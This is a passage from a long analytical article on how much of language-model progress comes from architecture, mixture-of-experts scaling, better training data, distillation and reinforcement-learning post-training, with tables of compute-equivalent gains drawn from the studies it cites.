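| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

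They conclude that the two attention methods depend on scale because both did badly in the small model and in the larger one came close to a gain of 1, which means no improvement. Neither method exceeded 1, so the experiment doesn't show that they help at scale. These gains are also hard to reconcile with the final losses. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

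In the last row, the combined gain from these improvements fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, even though Sanderson and colleagues classify them as independent of compute. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, long before the models had finished improving. Still, some gains may shrink with scale, in which case a long list of improvements found in small models would help less in frontier models.

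These tests also led to a different conclusion about whether gains multiply. The separate gains in the small model multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. Sanderson and colleagues added components to an old design, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a modern one. Removing components could exaggerate the value of each one if those in a modern design depend on each other.

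Mixture-of-experts models are the most important test after the Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for them and didn't run experiments. The strongest evidence that the gain grows is in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss. The gain was larger when models used a smaller share of their experts for each token and when they were trained with more compute. By the paper's fitted coefficients, each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by roughly a quarter for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. That is much less than the doubling estimated for the Transformer over the LSTM.

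They then tested their formula beyond the range of their experiments, most of which used 3 × 10^20 FLOP or less. It predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is one comparison at a single scale, but a far more direct check than anyone has made for LSTMs.

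Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues also found in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) that the gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models widens as model size and training budget grow. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interprets their results as a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues therefore understate how much of past progress depended on scale.

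In 2022, Clark and colleagues reached the less favourable conclusion that models with experts are more efficient only up to a certain size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why later findings differ. Clark and colleagues made their models larger but kept the amount of training text fixed, and under those conditions the benefit of experts shrinks. The benefit grows when model size is fixed and the amount of text increases. Ludziejewski and colleagues varied both across more than 280 experiments and found that the savings increase with scale when developers choose the best combination of size and text for each budget.

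*Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models follow similar scaling rules, and that mixture-of-experts models use training data only about 16% more efficiently. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, so the gain would stay roughly fixed as scale increases. Published gains range from well under 2x to about 20x, probably in part because "mixture of experts" covers designs from a few large experts to hundreds of small ones.

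If the gain at the 2023 frontier were 7 instead of 2, the reconstructed total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, closing most of the gap to 22,000. But a gain of 7 is doubtful for 2023, because Gundlach and colleagues date the better methods for increasing the number of experts to after the period they studied, which makes those methods more relevant to progress since then.

Scale dependence also affects which inventions researchers find. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that, in the work with Sanderson, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A method that looks useless in a small test could be valuable in a large run. But a large enough advantage is hard to miss. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. A badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor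 of only 100 instead of 1,000, but whoever tried it would still notice.

### The Transformer plus a factor of ten?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes from this work that the Transformer was a very large advance and the Chinchilla correction an important one, but that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably combine to a factor of less than 10, or about 30% a year. He gets this rough total by multiplying a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for methods they left out.

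This covers less than most estimates of software progress. Byrnes treats better data, methods for handling long texts, faster code and reinforcement learning separately, and he considers several of them very important. He says he is far from an expert. His first version put the total at 3 to 5, and he raised it after readers objected.

One of those readers argued that the field has produced more than 40 innovations and listed 15 from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. The reader estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a 2-fold gain by itself. Hans Gundlach replied that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that his group considers many of the later methods important. The study is therefore weak evidence about the rate of invention today. The reader's list doesn't establish that rate either, because some of the 15 innovations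 concern data or post-training and most have no measured gain.

The same reader pointed to DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021. Gopher used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The reader saw nothing in Gopher's published methods that would explain the gap and took it as evidence of many unpublished improvements. Byrnes thinks the training data are at least as likely an explanation, because Gopher's included about 20 times more text from books. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. It is also awkward as evidence of progress over time, because the older model needed less compute.

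Another commenter objected that experiments as small as Gundlach and colleagues' could easily miss benefits that appear only in large models. This is a serious objection to Byrnes's factor of 10. The exponents of the Retro and modern Transformers differ by only 0.004, but the gain from the first to the second would still grow if that difference persisted up to frontier scale.

The best-known argument for many inventions comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that frontier companies regularly find ways to multiply the value of their compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. He guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Twelve gains of 1.2 multiply to about 9, so a steady supply of small improvements could easily produce that rate. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure double-counts some hardware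 gains and includes better data.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains overlap doesn't refute Amodei. If a company tests each change on top of its current best recipe, the measured gains do multiply, at least at the scale of the test. It's unclear whether the gains persist in much larger runs, and companies don't publish the experiments that would show this.

Scale dependence also can't explain progress that happens without more compute. In his February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. He thinks better data is the more likely cause, but adds that better data could also make loss fall faster with compute.

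## How much of the gain is better training data?

Beren Millidge's case for data, published in August 2025, rests largely on a comparison of two model families. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks, so he attributes most of the difference to training data. He thinks a model trained on Llama 2's kind of data would need many times more compute to match Qwen3, even if that data were unlimited. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for years on questions like those in an exam, and Llama 2 to an equally gifted child who has never seen such questions.

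As far as Millidge knows, nobody released a model with GPT-4's compute and GPT-3's data. He expects such a model would have done much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Without that comparison, analysts credit the difference to scale or algorithms.

He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. These developers spend much more on compute, but he finds it plausible that data spending is growing about as fast, by a factor of 3 to 4 each year. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers in the subjects that developers want models to master. Some also buys practice environments for reinforcement learning.

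Millidge says this is an informal argument based on his experience in the field. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves them. Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate data quality either, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge therefore proposed training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on 2022 and 2025 data, in all four combinations, using the same compute each time. He said he would bet heavily that the data matters more than the recipe.

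### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, the Reddit-linked pages, to UltraFineWeb, web pages selected with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

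They trained combinations of these on budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokeniser and passage length throughout. At each budget they searched for the best split of compute between parameters and text. They scored the models on ten easy benchmarks and calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the older one's score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
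|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Better recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both together | About 15× (from the yearly gain) | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more efficiency gains from data than from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because gains in compute multiply, it is fairer to divide the credit using logarithms. The natural logarithms of the two gains are 2.48 for data and 1.31 for recipes, so data accounts for about 65% of the combined gain, rather than the three quarters that a reader could easily infer from the ratio.

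But the two gains don't fully multiply. Their product is 44×, while the joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years. This may seem to conflict with Patel and Han's finding that recipe and data have mostly additive effects on benchmark scores. The sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP.

When the score gains from two improvements add, their compute savings multiply only if each tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by the same number of points. Suppose better data adds 6 points and a better recipe adds 3, while the first tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by 6 points and the next lowers it by 20. Better data alone then offsets a tenfold cut, and the better recipe alone offsets half of one on a logarithmic scale, or about a 3.2-fold cut. Together they add 9 points, of which 6 offset the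 first tenfold cut. The other 3 offset only 3 of the 20 points lost in the second, so the joint saving is about 14-fold instead of 32-fold. The real curves may have a similar shape, or the advantages of new data and recipes may be smaller at small compute budgets.

Because of this overlap, data's share of the gain depends on which change is counted first. If 12.0 and 3.7 are both gains over the 2019 starting point, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain when counted first and 52% when counted second. The average, or Shapley value, is 72%. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order, at least in these experiments.

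How well the two gains combine is less certain, partly because each of the 49 combinations was trained only once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead. It tested whether removing part of an architecture changed the benefit of a certain kind of data, and at first estimated a large interaction of −0.69. But the versions with and without that part had started from different random values in 53 of their 140 shared components. When the shared components started from the same values, the estimate became +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

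A bigger limitation is that the grid leaves much of the estimated progress unexplained. The usual estimate for pre-training is progress of 3 times a year, which compounds to a factor of 729 over six years. The grid accounts for a factor of about 15, leaving a factor of nearly 50 that could come from data, recipes or errors in the original estimate. Patel and Han suggest several reasons for the gap. They didn't test better tokenisers, text written by other models or new material from human experts, and their datasets are mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. They also may not have used the best recipes from each year. Some recipe changes help only in large models or on long passages, and others matter mainly because they stop large runs from failing. Their largest training run used 10^19 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about 300,000 times as much.

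### One recipe, many datasets

There is better evidence on data at larger scales, because researchers can hold the training recipe fixed and change only the text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a testbed for this. Participants select training text from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then train a model with a standard recipe and test it on 53 tasks. The standard models have 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters and training budgets of 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

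Li and colleagues made a dataset, DCLM-Baseline, by extracting the text from web pages more cleanly, removing duplicates and then filtering for quality. Of the filters they tried, a simple classifier worked best. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half ordinary web pages and half examples of good text, which were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then kept the tenth of documents that most resembled the good examples. Averaged over 22 tasks, a model trained on these documents scored 3.5 points higher than one trained on documents chosen by a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

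A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 51% on the MMLU exam. The same model trained with the same recipe on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another web dataset, scored 37%. With half as many tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the model still scored 38%. The better data therefore cut the compute needed to reach the same score as with FineWeb-Edu by slightly more than half, even though FineWeb-Edu was already carefully filtered.

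The comparisons with released models are more striking but harder to interpret. The model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B with a seventh of the compute. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens reached 64%, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size, so some of the extra compute probably improved it little. The table also illustrates the problem with comparing Qwen3 and Llama 2. Llama 3 8B scored 20 points higher than Llama 2 7B, but it used nearly 9 times as much compute by the 6ND formula.

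Gundlach and colleagues interpret the DataComp-LM results as a 10-fold gain for DCLM-Baseline. But they note that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, the same factor they allowed for better data in small models. This suggests that web datasets changed fairly little for years and then improved sharply with a good filter. The 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiment is consistent with this because their series ends with a newer dataset, but the gain may not have come at a steady rate of 1.51 times a year.

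### Does filtering help less at larger scale?

In the DataComp-LM experiments, the ranking of datasets changed little as models grew. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. This suggests that researchers can choose data using small models, but the experiments didn't test the important case where filtering leaves too little text for a single pass. The pool grew in proportion to the training run, with about 57 tokens of raw web text per training token, so a filter that kept 2% of the pool left just enough. Frontier developers can't enlarge the web to match their budgets, so with strict filters they would have to repeat text.

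Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the same web archive, applied five filters and trained models for many passes over each version. The mildest filter kept about half of the text, while the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept only 2.1%, or around 14 million tokens. They judged the models mainly by their average loss on three other text collections.

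With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. In a model of 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters, but in models of 330 million or more, it beat all five after enough training. Filtered text loses value when a model sees it repeatedly, and larger models seem able to learn from poor text without losing what they learned from good text. They even benefited from web documents whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled, where related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

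Mohri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Extrapolating to the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, they predicted that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb, the second strictest of the five filters, at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pre-training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The archive is 24,000 times larger than any pool they tested, so the exact crossover is very uncertain. There is better evidence for the general trend that looser filtering works better as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found in models of images and text that keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best with little compute, while looser filters won when training was up to 20 times longer.

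The benefit of filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, while the Transformer's advantage increases. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering helps larger models less, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Their 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP may be considerably smaller in a frontier model, so data's share of 65% to 72% may not apply there. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) says data has been the main driver of pre-training efficiency for many years, but expects better methods to become more important as text runs short.

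But filters may still raise benchmark scores after they stop reducing loss. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier could improve benchmark results without lowering loss on text considered high quality. If that is common at large scale, estimates of how much progress comes from data will be higher when they are based on benchmarks than when they are based on loss.

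### Learning from a larger model

Besides filtering text that people have already written, developers can have a larger model produce training material for a smaller one. Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, considers this the strongest part of the argument for the importance of data. In distillation, the smaller model usually learns from the larger model's full set of predictions. Ordinary training shows a model only which token came next, but the larger model also assigns probabilities to the other tokens that could have come next, so the smaller model gets more information from each one. With synthetic data, the larger model writes text for the smaller one to train on.

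The essay's example, DistilBERT, is less clear-cut than the figures of 97% of the ability for 3% of the compute suggest. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports a score of 77.0 on a set of language tasks, compared with 79.5 for its teacher, BERT. That is 97% of BERT's score, but an older system, ELMo, already scored 68.7, so DistilBERT closes about three quarters of the gap between ELMo and BERT. A compute-equivalent gain requires equal performance, and gaining the last 2.5 points could take much more compute.

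The figure of 3% is also questionable. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours, but don't give a comparable figure for BERT. They compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that used 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of that. If the 3% comes from this comparison, it is based on a model that wasn't DistilBERT's teacher, and the real saving could be much smaller than thirtyfold.

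The student also benefited from compute already used to train the teacher, because it started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When Sanh and colleagues started it from random values instead, its score fell by 3.7 points, more than the gap between student and teacher.

Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on how many students share it. If n students share one teacher, then:

gain = C_direct / (C_student + C_teacher / n)

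C_direct is the compute needed to reach the same ability without a teacher. Suppose this is 100 units, training the teacher also takes 100, and training each student takes 3. Counting only the student's compute gives a gain of about 33. If ten students share the teacher, the gain is about 7.7. If there is only one student, the total is 103 units and the gain is slightly below 1, so distillation uses more compute than training without a teacher. These figures leave out the compute used to run the teacher to produce its predictions.

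Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion from experiments at Apple with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saves compute if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's own compute budget isn't too large. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is better. With enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches a loss at least as low as distillation. A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because beyond some point the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse.

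Leaving out the teacher model is therefore reasonable when measuring catch-up progress, as long as the second developer can use the first developer's model. But it makes the frontier look easier to advance than it is.

Synthetic text raises the same accounting problem less visibly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trains models of up to 600 million parameters partly on paraphrases of existing text, and leaves the computation for generating the paraphrases out of training compute because it happens outside the training run. The omission can be large. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter of the generating model, while training on that token takes roughly 6 per parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model is three times the size of the model being trained, generating the text takes about as much computation as one pass of training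 on it. The generation compute per model falls if developers reuse the text in later runs.

Millidge's main example of synthetic data is Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained heavily on text written by larger ones. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 averaged 57.9 across all 53 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, averaged 46.3. The comparison doesn't include Phi-3's training token count, so it doesn't show how much compute the synthetic text saved.

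Distillation probably doesn't explain most of the measured progress, because Ho and colleagues still found rapid progress in their 2025 study when they excluded known distilled models. But analysts can exclude only the models they know were distilled. Ho writes in his Epoch AI essay that there is some chance OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. If so, even a leading model's training compute would be understated.

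### How much is preparation for the tests?

Training data tailored to benchmarks can raise scores more than they improve general ability. At the extreme, the data contain the test questions. Li and colleagues checked DCLM-Baseline for this by removing text that matched questions and answers from two benchmarks, then training the model again. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, and its score on the other benchmark also rose slightly. Memorised questions therefore don't explain the gains from DCLM-Baseline on these tests.

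Training on similar questions is harder to rule out. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch a paraphrased test question, but it doesn't measure how well a model would do on work unlike both the training tasks and the tests.

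The best filter in DataComp-LM favoured text that resembles questions and explanations, which many of the tests also contain. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline did less well on code and maths, even after Li and colleagues added data for those subjects. They attribute this to their focus on language understanding. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering a chosen subject out of the training text made the loss on that subject fall more slowly as compute grew. Measured on that subject alone, filtering has a compute-equivalent gain below 1, and that gain falls further as compute grows.

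Training a model on one subject has mixed effects on its performance in others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. One model improved from 46% to 80% on a set of maths problems but fell from 61% to 34% on legal tasks and from 27% to under 3% on medical exam questions. The medical score is far below what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form rather than lost medical knowledge. Another model improved from 84% to 89% on the same maths problems and by one to three points on legal and financial tasks. Training on maths doesn't have to damage other abilities, but most of the benefit may be limited to maths and similar tasks.

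The evidence from image recognition is more reassuring. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests by following the original procedures. Every model scored much lower on the new versions, but the models that had done best on the old tests also did best on the new ones. Years of work on the same tests had inflated the scores but had not made the ranking misleading. It is harder to draw the same conclusion about language models, because developers now tailor the training data to the abilities being tested, and because the new image tests were built to be as similar as possible to the old ones.

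Benchmarks could substantially overstate the yearly rate of progress even if most of the improvement is real. Suppose software progress is 10 times a year on benchmarks, better data accounts for 70% of that on a logarithmic scale, and half of the data gain helps only with work resembling the tests. Progress on other work would be 10^0.65, or about 4.5 times a year. If only a fifth of the data gain were that narrow, the rate would be about 7 times a year. These fractions are made up, and no one has measured the real one. The overstatement is probably smaller for someone who uses models mainly for programming or maths, because developers aim much of their data at that work.

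## What do post-training and reasoning models add?

Much of this targeted data goes into post-training, which became far more important after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that worked. The model also learns to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

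Post-training is the hardest stage to measure, partly because few developers publish how much compute it takes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. For Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI had to assume in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that post-training added between 1% and 100% of the original model's compute. That range makes the model's total compute uncertain by only a factor of 2, but its post-training compute is uncertain by a factor of 100, which is far too much to calculate a yearly trend.

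Better records wouldn't remove the other difficulty. A reasoning model also uses more compute for each answer, so its overall saving depends on how many questions it answers, which a single training-efficiency figure can't show. Suppose reasoning training lets a developer reach some score with 10^25 FLOP of training instead of 10^26, but makes each answer 25,000 tokens longer. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs an extra 5 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. This extra compute cancels the training saving of 9 × 10^25 FLOP after 18 billion answers, ignoring that the alternative model would probably be larger and use more compute per token. A company that handles a billion questions a day would reach that point in under three weeks, while a small group with one project never would.

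### Estimates for single techniques

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad set of estimates in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They ran no experiments and instead compared published results. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was at least 20. Some of Davidson and colleagues' other results show how much the gains and costs varied:

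| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
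| Training on clean science text, then taking a majority vote | Over 6 on two science and engineering tests, over 2,000 on two maths tests | 10% | Over 16× and over 64× |

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says the study found that each technique usually gave a gain of 5 to 30 times. These are not yearly rates, and the gains may not multiply when techniques are combined. Davidson and colleagues left open how much the techniques would achieve together and how the gains change with training compute. The figures are also dated. Reasoning training now builds step-by-step reasoning into the model, so a developer can't add the old ninefold gain from prompting for it on top.

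### A tenfold gain from reasoning training

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from early reasoning models in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on:

1. Take OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training and fit an S-shaped curve that relates their scores on a benchmark to their pre-training compute.
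2. Find the compute at which this curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide that by GPT-4o's training compute.

On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the result was about 9. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

The result is very sensitive to the slope of the fitted curve, as in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. Ho and Berg note that their estimate may be too low because later GPT models also had better pre-training methods, which make the curve steeper than compute alone would.

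They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH and Mock AIME, and for Anthropic's Claude models. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They think this is plausibly more than the Transformer contributed. It is more than the fixed gain of 7.2 in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but less than the more than 300-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated at the compute frontier of 2023.

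The tenfold gain doesn't apply to every task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including GeoBench, in which models have to work out where a photo was taken. The gains were largest in maths and programming, where a program can easily check answers and so provide a training signal.

The only yearly figure for post-training in Ho's Epoch AI essay is 3 times a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning, and Ho doubts it was meant seriously. Multiplying it by the usual pre-training rate of 3 gives 9, close to Ho's own guess of 10 for all stages, but this would count some post-training gains twice, because several of the published "pre-training" rates come from benchmark scores that already include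 them.

### Better training or longer answers?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could compare the same trained model in both modes. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain appeared without extended thinking, and they credited that half to training. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.2.

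But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers also explain some of the half credited to training. An October 2025 analysis of the same Epoch AI data corrects for this by comparing the models at equal answer length. It fits a line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths, then reads off the score at the length Claude 3.5 Sonnet used.

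On the hardest MATH problems, this score is 6 percentage points above the older model's. Letting the new model write up to 30 times as much adds another 28 points, so longer answers account for 82% of the 34-point gain. On this line, each doubling of length adds about 6 points. Without extended thinking, if the new model writes twice as much as the old one, it scores about 12 points higher, and half of that gain comes from length.

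| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This is a better estimate of what users pay for the improvement, but it doesn't mean that 82% would have happened without reinforcement learning, because training taught the model to make good use of such long answers. The older model appears at only one length, so these data don't show how much it would have gained from writing more. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company.

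The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models from Alibaba and Google on 48,000 maths problems. On most of the maths tests, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The compute-equivalent gain would then be above 1 for a user who asks once and below 1 for a user who can sample a thousand answers and check them.

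One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly trains a model to select approaches it could already use. Cheng and colleagues found that Alibaba's model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question after training, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 samples from the original model. On a planning task where the original rarely succeeded, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. So reinforcement learning sometimes does more than reduce the number of samples needed.

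### Does this count as efficiency?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reinforcement learning among changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A commenter replied that a small model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can match a larger one that has had neither, so the efficiency gain can be measured like any other.

Byrnes answered that the rates he was disputing don't include these methods. Ho and colleagues measured loss on text in 2024, and Amodei discussed reinforcement learning separately from his estimate of fourfold progress a year. The commenter replied that loss is no longer a good measure of progress, because developers have shifted their effort from predicting text to reasoning.

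The commenter has the better argument when the older model can already do some of the task. GPT-4o answers many science questions correctly, so it makes sense to ask how much more pre-training it would need to match o1. The conversion becomes less meaningful as the gain grows. Ho and Berg warn that a very large gain can imply a pre-training run for which there isn't enough text. The 2,000-fold gain on maths tests in the 2023 study is hard to interpret as a saving because nobody could have carried out the equivalent run. A forecaster still has to include these methods somehow, because they account for much of the recent improvement.

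### Does reinforcement learning work better at larger scale?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing recipes for reinforcement learning, mostly on maths problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted this curve to each recipe:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling the recipe approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

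In one test, they replaced the loss function in their best recipe with an older one. The loss function is the formula that turns marked attempts into adjustments to the model. B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 with the ceiling held fixed. For two recipes with the same ceiling, the curve gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 1.77/2.01), so the newer loss function's advantage grows by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute. This improvement is scale-dependent, but much less so than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, which roughly doubles with each tenfold increase.

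Other changes affect the ceiling, A. In an early recipe, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The fitted curve implies that the less precise version would never reach 0.55, so the gain at that score is infinite. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Small tests can also mislead. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.

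Ho cites these results as evidence that progress in reinforcement learning depends on scale. They show that some recipes make better use of additional reinforcement learning, but not whether the whole method helps more on larger pre-trained models. There is good reason to expect that it does, because when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, they get the same mark and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in a thousand tries, the chance is 1.6%.

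The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Forethought reports that reinforcement learning on small models levels off at far lower performance than on larger models with longer training. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The two models also differed in design and pre-training, so size might not be the cause. However, Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched larger ones on some benchmarks after 16,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning.

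Nobody has run a clean experiment, which would require pre-training models of many sizes in the same way, then giving each one well-tuned reinforcement learning. Forethought adds that the main benefit of reinforcement learning is probably better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure. Cheng and colleagues also found that curves fitted early in training predicted later results better for some tasks and training mixtures than for others. A scaling law for maths may therefore be a poor guide to reinforcement learning on other tasks.

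### Has software progress sped up?

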